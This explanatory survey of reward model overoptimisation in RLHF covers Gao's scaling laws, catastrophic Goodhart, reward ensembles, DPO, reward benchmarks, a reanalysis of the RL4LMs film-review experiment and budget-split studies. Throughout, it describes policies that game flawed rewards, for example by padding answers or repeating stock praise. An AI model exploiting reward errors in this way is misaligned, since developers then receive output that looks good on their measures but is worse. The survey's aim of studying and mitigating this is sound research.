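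For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4. The formula cannot hold near the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning should not be compared at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to reach the same reward. In best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL but affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

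### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of $\hat x$, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

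If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the average gold reward is 0.8 times the proxy reward. A proxy reward of 5 then corresponds to an average gold reward of 4, and a proxy reward of 10 to an average of 8. The proxy overestimates the gold reward, but optimising the proxy further still raises the average gold reward.

Since the measured gold reward falls, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on text unlike its training comparisons. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments with the same kind of prompts.

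If this diagnosis is correct, collecting new comparisons during training should help, because they cover the text the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at $d = 2.7$ from 1.36 to about 3.2. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

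The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so their errors may be correlated, and its labels contain no noise. The experiments leave out the difference between what a judge selects and what the judge wants. They would also count a policy as successful if it exploited errors in the gold model.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For runs with 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, Gao and colleagues could fit all the reinforcement learning results with one value of $\alpha$, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Early gains were therefore similar across reward model sizes, but with a larger reward model they lasted longer and reached a higher peak.

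*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes the same pattern with full-sized systems. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length was much more stable, and the policy achieved the highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more. It had less to gain because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. Two sizes are a weak basis for predicting what much larger policies would do.

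More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not raise it. Sifa and colleagues had only 417 pairs, yet their reward model did clearly better than chance. The threshold probably depends on the task and the model, since CommonGen is a much narrower task than following arbitrary instructions and their reward model was larger than any of Gao's proxies.

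Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, and a policy has no information about any of the others. If a fraction $p$ of responses suits a given prompt, the policy is choosing the best of roughly $2pM$ candidates, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With a KL budget of $K$, the average gain $\Delta$ obeys

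$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, then with 10,000 comparisons the logarithm is 5.3 and the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the maximum gain is 4.5 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by just over a third and justifies only 4.6 more units of KL.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons covering 1,000 prompts. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, although a real reward model generalises to similar text. The formula gives an upper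 limit, so it levels off where Gao's curves turn downwards.

### Does the KL penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, as measured by KL. At the same KL, a run with a strong penalty had about the same gold reward as a run with none, but its proxy reward was higher, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. The penalised run also stopped moving sooner. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty acts like early stopping, and warned that the result might be sensitive to their PPO settings.

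The film-review experiment, where removing the penalty led to stock praise and lower coherence ratings, may not contradict this. Sifa and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps, when the unpenalised policy had moved much further. If they had stopped that run when its KL matched the penalised policy's, the two might have been equally coherent, in which case early stopping would have prevented the hacking as well as the penalty did.

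The two studies also measured harm differently. Sifa and colleagues relied partly on perplexity under GPT-2, which favours penalised policies because GPT-2 was also the reference model. The penalty could therefore improve the balance between sentiment and perplexity even if it had no effect on a gold reward. The coherence ratings don't have this problem, but they exist only for the finished policies. To settle the question, researchers would need ratings of both policies at several matched values of KL.

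The choice of reference model may matter more than how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to it. Ackermann and colleagues, who periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, tested whether gradually weakening the penalty would work as well. They kept the original reference and divided the coefficient by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third, and so on. In theory, this schedule leads to the same ideal policies as the resets. It improved on a fixed penalty, but resets did better still. They suggest that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. If so, distance from the starting model is not the only thing that matters, and Gao's result applies to the ordinary penalty rather than to every constraint.

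*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that although a KL limit narrows the set of policies under consideration, training still favors the policy in that set that scores highest on the flawed reward. It therefore proposes correcting the reward to account for its possible errors.

### Rare but extreme errors

A limit on KL divergence protects against a flawed reward only if high rewards require a large change in the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this condition can fail. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often the starting policy produces outputs for which $X$ is very large.

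A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then exploit the error by producing an output with an error of at least $t$ in a small fraction $c/t$ of cases and behaving normally otherwise. This raises the average proxy reward by about $c$. If the starting policy produces such outputs with probability $q$, the cost in KL is approximately

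$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

Suppose $q$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and the policy gains an extra 10 points of reward through errors. If the errors are 1,000 points each, it has to produce them 1 percent of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.09. If they are a million points each, the KL divergence is below 0.0002. As the errors grow, the KL divergence approaches zero while the extra reward stays at 10, and the outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

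If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, the same strategy requires more KL as the errors get larger. Gaining an extra 10 points takes about 500 in KL with errors of 100, and 5,000 with errors of 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the ideal policy grow without limit.

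To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These two models therefore appear to have no exploits that earn extreme rewards with little KL divergence.

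However, light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good outcome. The positive result also requires the error to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. Gao's falling curves suggest the same. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors are largest on the answers that have become too long to be useful.

The film-review reward cannot produce the extreme case, because a sentiment score has a maximum of 1. Rare outputs could add very little to the average reward, so to raise it the policy had to change its writing in general, which incurred a large penalty. A penalty that works well for a bounded reward can therefore still fail for an unbounded one.

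### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, for example by using the lowest score as the policy's reward. Suppose four models score a sound summary at 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, and a nonsensical one at 3.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Training against the first model alone would favour the nonsensical summary. The lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the ensemble favours the sound one.

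*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious scoring of this kind in Gao's set-up, with a gold model supplying the labels. For best-of-n, cautious scoring eliminated overoptimisation over the range tested and improved results by up to 70 percent. For PPO, ensembles usually did better than a single reward model, but eliminating overoptimisation also required a suitable KL penalty. The ensemble changes which outputs score well, and the penalty limits how far the policy moves, so it makes sense that they work better together.

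An ensemble doesn't protect against an error that all its members share. If all four models score long answers too highly, the lowest score still rises with length. Copies of one pretrained model are likely to share such errors, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites earlier work that found ensembles more effective when each member had its own pretraining run. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so the paper instead uses one shared network with several small output layers and takes the minimum of their scores. This saves a great deal of memory, but members that share nearly all their parameters have fewer ways to differ.

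### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there might seem to be nothing to overoptimise. But a reward is still implicit in the method. With $\beta$ once again as the penalty coefficient, rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

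DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the last term cancels, and trains the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen text's probability to the rejected text's. Doubling the chosen text's probability and halving the rejected text's multiplies this ratio by four. Halving the chosen text's probability and cutting the rejected text's to an eighth has the same effect on the ratio, and so gives the same loss. But in the second case both texts have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to texts that nobody compared.

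*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also show quality rising and then falling as KL divergence grows. These methods have no proxy score to plot, so the paper measured how often GPT-4 judged the policy's output better than the human answer in the dataset. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The formula can only be an approximation here, because it can predict win rates below zero.

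The paper also tested a correction for length, the most obvious exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation in preference training can begin before the first pass over the data is complete, so reducing the number of passes does not reliably prevent it.

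### Do reward model benchmarks predict the result?

Training a policy is a slow way to find out whether a reward model is any good, so benchmarks test the reward model directly by checking whether it picks the better response from a prepared set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most of these areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25 percent.

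The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used one policy to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, with 17 different reward models. Before PPO it averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had been built from a different model than the policy, and changing the KL coefficient did not close the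 gap. A reward model trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF, and they recommend copying a top reward model's training recipe rather than using the model itself.

The difference between best-of-n and PPO fits Gao's curves. Choosing the best of 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the initial policy, so the reward model is still scoring ordinary text, much like the text in the benchmark. PPO can move the policy much further.

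Malik and colleagues may also have understated the differences between reward models under PPO, because they reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which leaves out any later decline. Two reward models could lead to equally good best checkpoints even if one policy then collapsed and the other remained stable.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. It compares two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following. The larger reward model produced the worse policy, so size is not a dependable guide across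 different families of reward models. *R-Align* proposes checking a reward model's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

Other studies found benchmark scores unreliable, especially among strong reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that scores on the original RewardBench were related to quality overall, but that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training. This may be partly because developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues noticed that outside developers' models performed less consistently across the old and new versions than their own models did, which would fit this explanation.

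*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims to match the results of trained policies more closely than two earlier benchmarks do. Its rank correlation with PPO results is 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the others. All three values are possible when ranking six reward models, and if there were only six, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

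## Did RL4LMs show that reward data is worth more than demonstrations?

A research group with a fixed budget can pay people to write demonstrations or to label text for a reward model. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues tested this choice on the film-review task, using different amounts of human data for each option. They concluded that a learned reward gave better results than imitation did with five times as much data. Their paper says that reinforcement learning "can be" more data efficient. The Allen Institute for AI's GRUE project page describes reward modelling as more data-efficient than supervised learning without that qualification, which is a much broader claim than the experiment supports.

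### Two uses of the same reviews

Both methods drew on the same set of labelled reviews. The RL4LMs source code uses 20,000 of the dataset's 25,000 training reviews for training and the rest for validation. For imitation, it selects only the positive reviews, cuts each one in half, and trains GPT-2 to write the second half from the first. About half of the 20,000 reviews are positive, which gives 10,000 demonstrations. Ramamurthy and colleagues also ran the training with half of these demonstrations and with a tenth.

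The reward for reinforcement learning was the score from a DistilBERT classifier trained on 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 reviews labelled positive or negative. A classifier trained on the full set then scored every model's continuations. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five random seeds.

| Training | Human data | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
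| Untrained GPT-2 | None | 0.489 ± 0.006 | 32.4 ± 0.1 | 0.294 ± 0.001 |
| Imitation | 1,000 positive reviews | 0.531 ± 0.005 | 34.8 ± 0.1 | 0.313 ± 0.004 |
| Imitation | 5,000 positive reviews | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 35.0 ± 0.2 | 0.314 ± 0.002 |
| Imitation | 10,000 positive reviews | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 35.5 ± 0.1 | 0.312 ± 0.002 |
| PPO | No labels | 0.492 ± 0.010 | 33.6 ± 0.3 | 0.321 ± 0.015 |
| PPO | 2,000 labels | 0.598 ± 0.017 | 35.9 ± 1.4 | 0.339 ± 0.012 |
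| PPO | 10,000 labels | 0.593 ± 0.026 | 36.0 ± 2.2 | 0.314 ± 0.046 |
| PPO | 20,000 labels | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 0.287 ± 0.008 |
| NLPO | No labels | 0.487 ± 0.010 | 32.6 ± 0.2 | 0.299 ± 0.003 |
| NLPO | 2,000 labels | 0.599 ± 0.007 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 0.289 ± 0.009 |
| NLPO | 10,000 labels | 0.617 ± 0.021 | 33.4 ± 0.4 | 0.281 ± 0.006 |
| NLPO | 20,000 labels | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 ± 0.6 | 0.288 ± 0.010 |

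The headline claim compares PPO on 2,000 labels with imitation of 10,000 reviews. PPO scored 0.109 higher than untrained GPT-2 and imitation scored 0.050 higher, so PPO gained about twice as much from a fifth as many examples. The 0.059 difference between them is more than three times the larger standard deviation, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it.

In the runs without labels, which serve as a control, the classifier had presumably learned nothing about sentiment, and neither algorithm improved on untrained GPT-2. The gain therefore came from the labels and not from reinforcement learning alone.

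### Five times as much data

The factor of five depends on which budgets Ramamurthy and colleagues tried. Imitation achieved 84 percent of its total gain with the first 1,000 reviews, and the next 9,000 added only 0.008 to its score. If they had continued to 100,000 reviews and the score had stayed flat, the factor would have been fifty. They also did not look for the number of labels at which PPO merely matches imitation, which must be below 2,000, so the results cannot show how many demonstrations a label is worth.

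PPO also gained little from extra labels. Its scores with 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels differ by less than one standard deviation. Perplexity fell at 20,000 labels, but the share of distinct word pairs fell too, so the text may have become easier to predict partly because it was more repetitive.

NLPO's score rose at each step, from 0.599 to 0.637. However, 0.637 is also the best score from the search over NLPO's settings. In the main comparison, NLPO scored 0.611 with the full set of labels, which would make the sequence 0.599, 0.617 and 0.611. Ramamurthy and colleagues cite the 0.611 result and a PPO score of 0.602 to argue that a better reward produces a better policy. Those scores exceed the 2,000-label results by 0.012 and 0.004, well within the variation between seeds.

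The effect may be small partly because sentiment is easy to learn. DistilBERT had already learned much about language before it saw any labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* mentions earlier work in which models trained to generate text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The first 2,000 labels may therefore have provided most of the accuracy needed for this task. Qualities such as factual accuracy or common sense could require far more labels.

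The KL penalty may also have limited how much a better classifier could help. With all 20,000 labels, PPO scored 0.838 without the penalty and 0.546 with the strictest KL target, barely above the 0.539 that imitation reached. Changing the penalty, which requires no human data, therefore affected the score far more than a tenfold increase in labels did.

### A judge that resembles the reward

The scores in the table come from a classifier of the same kind as the reward model, trained on the same dataset. The reward model trained on 20,000 labels has the same training data as this classifier, and the one trained on 2,000 labels has a subset of it.

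Suppose both classifiers overrate the phrase "a must see". PPO can discover this and use the phrase constantly, which raises its score with both. A model that imitates reviews gets no feedback from either classifier, so it uses the phrase about as often as reviewers do. If $s$ is the true sentiment of a text and $e$ is the judge's error, the measured gain is

$$\Delta J = \Delta s + \Delta e.$$

PPO systematically tends to raise $e$ whenever the reward model makes the same error as the judge, while imitation has no such tendency. The scores in the table do not separate the two terms.

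Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics perform the same task, although researchers mostly study them separately. He lists false correlations among their shared problems. In the data-budget experiment, the reward model and the evaluation metric overlapped nearly completely, and any false correlation in the film reviews could have influenced both training and evaluation.

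An example in Hugging Face's TRL documentation also takes its reward from a small classifier fine-tuned on this dataset. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, HackerNoon's repost of an appendix to the DPO paper, describes a film-review experiment that started from similar tools. The default models wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards, so the experiment used GPT-2 Large as the base model and a larger sentiment classifier as the ground truth.

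### What the raters found

Ramamurthy and colleagues collected human ratings on a five-point scale, which provide a check that does not depend on the classifier. The classifier scores below come from the main experiment, so they differ slightly from those in the budget table.

| Model | Gain in classifier score | Human rating: sentiment | Gain in human rating | Human rating: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
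| Untrained GPT-2 | – | 3.10 | – | 3.60 |
| Imitation | 0.050 | 3.43 | 0.33 | 3.51 |
| PPO | 0.113 | 3.58 | 0.48 | 3.46 |
| NLPO | 0.122 | 3.61 | 0.51 | 3.49 |

PPO's gain was 2.3 times as large as imitation's when measured by the classifier and about 1.5 times when measured by the raters. The raters ranked the methods in the same order as the classifier, but the differences in their ratings were not statistically significant (p = 0.591 for PPO against imitation and p = 0.404 for NLPO against imitation). Coherence was also about equal (p = 0.9 for both comparisons).

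Some of the paper's p-values are inconsistent, but the problem seems limited to comparisons that include a warm-started model. Among the other 21 comparisons, a larger sentiment gap never has a larger p-value, so the two results for imitation look sound.

The models may differ in quality even though the difference in their ratings was not statistically significant. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the gap between two averages of 300 ratings has a standard error of about 0.08. The true advantage of PPO over imitation could then be from zero to about 0.3 points. The study would have needed about 700 independent ratings per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.15 points in a single comparison.

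In their summary table, however, Ramamurthy and colleagues appear to mark reinforcement learning as better than supervised learning on film reviews in human evaluation. According to the caption, all the table's conclusions rest on statistical analysis. Raters did find text from the policies trained without a KL penalty significantly more positive than the supervised model's, but it was also less coherent and full of stock praise, so it would be a poor basis for the claim.

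The raters also never saw the comparison that supports the main claim. The PPO and NLPO models they rated came from the main experiment, and the list of rated models includes none whose reward came from only 2,000 labels. Raters might have seen a similar gap, since PPO's classifier scores barely changed with the number of labels, but this is a guess.

### Why imitation levels off

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Goldberg (2023) wrote that he had long been puzzled about why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. On the film-review task, the two methods have different objectives, which explains much of reinforcement learning's advantage.

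Let $q$ be the distribution of continuations found in positive reviews. The average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(q \mid x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of $q$, which training cannot change. The loss is lowest when the policy $\pi$ equals $q$. A perfect imitator would therefore be exactly as positive as real positive reviews, on average. More demonstrations bring the policy closer to $q$, but they do not make $q$ any more positive.

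Real positive reviews also contain plot summaries, cast lists and complaints. In an invented example, 40 percent of the continuations are praise that scores 0.95, and 60 percent retell the plot and score 0.50. A perfect imitator would average

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.68.$$

Suppose a policy starts with the same mixture and trains on the sentiment score with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of praise by $\exp(0.45/0.1)$, or about 90. Praise then makes up 98 percent of its output, and the average score is 0.94. The policy had no better reviews to learn from than the imitator, but it scores higher because it rarely retells plots.

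This is an advantage of using a reward if the goal is the most positive text possible, as in the GRUE task. Imitation has the right training objective for writing a believable positive review, but its output gets a lower sentiment score because it includes the plot. A score based on similarity to real positive reviews might reverse the ranking.

The methods also trained on different openings. GPT-2 imitated only reviews that were positive overall, so few if any of its demonstrations showed how to turn a hostile opening into a favourable ending. In the RL4LMs code, reinforcement learning draws its openings from all 20,000 training reviews, positive and negative, and the validation set also includes both. The policy could practise this hardest part of the task however few labels the classifier had received. Imitation may have scored lower partly because its demonstrations lacked such examples.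 Separate scores for positive and negative openings would show how much this mattered.

The choice of task also favoured reinforcement learning. Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the data-budget experiment only on film reviews. According to the summary table, film reviews and casual conversation were the only two of the seven GRUE tasks in which reinforcement learning without a warm start beat supervised learning on automatic metrics. On CommonGen, untrained T5 mostly repeated its prompt, so reinforcement learning would have had far fewer useful outputs to reward.

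### What the data would cost

Comparing the number of examples treats a label and a written review as equally expensive. Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that labelling is probably easier than writing, which would strengthen their case. Suppose a label takes 20 seconds, a short review takes five minutes, and both are paid at 15 dollars an hour, the minimum the researchers paid their raters. Then 2,000 labels would cost about 170 dollars and 10,000 reviews 12,500 dollars. But 1,000 reviews, which achieved most of the gain from imitation, would cost only 1,250 dollars.

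However, the experiment used labels on complete reviews that people had already written. Anyone without such a collection would also need texts to label, and paying people to write 2,000 of them would add 2,500 dollars, making the labels more expensive than 1,000 demonstrations. Labeling text that the model generates would be cheaper, but the experiment did not test such labels, which may train a classifier better or worse than labels on real reviews.

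Reinforcement learning also needs more computation. With the settings listed in the paper, imitating 10,000 reviews takes about 1,560 updates. A PPO run takes 5,000, and it also has to train the value network and generate new text. The extra computation is small for a model the size of GPT-2, but for a large model it could cost more than is saved on labels.

A group can also use both kinds of data. PPO scored 0.626 with a warm start and 0.602 without one, and Ramamurthy and colleagues say that a combination works best. But the 0.626 result used all of the demonstrations and all of the labels. A group with a fixed budget would have to buy less of each, and the experiment did not include such a mixture.

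### A fairer comparison

The experiment does show that 2,000 sentiment labels were enough to train a useful reward for a small GPT-2, and that optimising this reward raised a similar classifier's score further than imitating 10,000 positive reviews did. Raters leaned the same way but did not confirm the advantage. Whether the same money would have been better spent on demonstrations is a different question, and a study designed to answer it would need several changes:

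1. **Use the same openings for both methods.** Writers would produce favourable continuations of both positive and negative openings, and labellers would judge the model's own continuations of those openings. The DPO developers' version of the task reduces the problem in another way, with openings of only two to eight tokens, which seldom commit a review to an opinion.
2. **Set budgets in money.** Each budget would cover writing or labelling, and the researchers would report computing costs alongside it. Budgets should start low enough to show where the two methods perform equally well, and some should be split between demonstrations and labels.
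3. **Draw new data for each seed.** The researchers would choose a new sample of reviews and retrain the classifier every time, so that the standard deviation includes luck in the choice of examples.
4. **Separate the data from the objective.** A third method would use the labels to train a classifier, have GPT-2 write several continuations of each opening, and then fine-tune GPT-2 on the ones that the classifier scored highest. If this did as well as PPO, the advantage would come from the labels and not from reinforcement learning.
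5. **Tune the KL penalty at every budget.** The researchers would also report how far each policy had moved from the starting model, since a strict or loose penalty can decide the comparison.
6. **Use an independent judge.** People who do not know which method produced a text would rate how positive it is and how well it follows its opening. They would rate models from every budget, including the smallest, with enough ratings to detect a difference of the size found in 2022.

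## What have later studies found about demonstrations and preference data?

Later researchers have fixed a budget, divided it between demonstrations and preference data in different ways, and trained a model on each split, which the film-review comparison did not do. Most train on the preferences with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so their results are better evidence about the two kinds of data than about PPO.

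### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) varied how a fixed number of training examples was divided between demonstrations and pairs of better and worse responses. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on totals of 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent were demonstrations and the rest were pairs. Each model trained on its demonstrations first and then on its pairs. The more than 1,000 training runs covered four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

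Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mix shifted towards preference data, often to three preference pairs for every demonstration. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best mix improved only modestly on demonstrations alone.

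Without demonstrations, the smaller models hardly improved on any task, and even the 8-billion-parameter model made only modest progress in mathematics. Using less than 10 percent of the budget for demonstrations raised performance on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 15 to 20 percent.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics responses. The base model often answered with only a word or phrase, even when its instructions asked for working in a set format. After training on preference pairs alone, the model showed some working but didn't follow the format. DPO penalises drift from its reference model, which here was the base model, so it discouraged the long worked solutions that the task needed. Untrained T5 caused the same problem when it was the reference model on CommonGen. On the mathematics task, a weaker penalty helped slightly, but a few hundred or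 a thousand demonstrations helped much more because they produced a reference model that already showed its working.

These results measure the amount of data by the number of examples, but demonstrations and preference pairs cost different amounts. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a preference pair 0.11 cents, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of 50 cents to a dollar for a demonstration and 67 cents for a preference judgement. They describe this as a ratio between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but the figures give a range of 0.75 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so a judgement may cost more than a demonstration. They also simulated ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. After some initial demonstrations, preference data remained the better purchase unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

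### How exact does the split have to be?

A research group that can afford only one large training run cannot try five splits. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, therefore looked for the whole range of splits that work nearly as well as the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations and $P(r)$ the resulting performance, the near-optimal region for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

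$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}.$$

If the best split reaches 80 percent accuracy and the tolerance is 10 percent, every split that reaches 72 percent belongs to the region.

They used the same four tasks, models of up to 14 billion parameters and, in most experiments, up to 15,000 examples. With a 10 percent tolerance, the region covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range on most tasks. The pattern was similar when GRPO replaced DPO. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one from the same family, which suggests a cheap procedure:

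1. Train the smallest model in the family on five different splits of the intended budget.
2. Mark the splits that come within 5 to 10 percent of the best result.
3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split met a 5 percent tolerance in 94.3 percent of cases and a 10 percent tolerance in 97.1 percent.

The width of the near-optimal region depends heavily on the tolerance. Most developers would consider a rise from 72 to 80 percent a large improvement, yet both results count as near-optimal under this definition. Because the tolerance is 10 percent of the peak, it also grows as models improve, from 4 points at a peak of 40 to 8 points at a peak of 80. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the region widens for larger models. If most of the range counts as near-optimal, a group that always divided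 its budget evenly would often succeed too, without training any small models.

The estimated training cost for supervised fine-tuning and DPO is between 0.002 and 0.03 cents per example, thousands of times less than human annotation. These estimates support ignoring computation when comparing costs, at least for small models. They don't cover methods such as PPO and GRPO, which also have to generate text during training.

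Neither budget study measured reward hacking. Wang and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary, and scored helpfulness with a reward model. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both. If a way of dividing the budget between demonstrations and preference data had taught a model to exploit these scorers, it would have appeared to work well.

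Both studies also tested models on the kind of problem the models had trained on. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included unfamiliar problems, such as molecular pathways missing from the training data. They gave each model eight passes over its data and varied the split between supervised training and reinforcement learning. One to three supervised passes followed by reinforcement learning generally worked best on unfamiliar problems. On the DNA task, this combination reached about 0.78 accuracy, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 for two models that had only supervised training.

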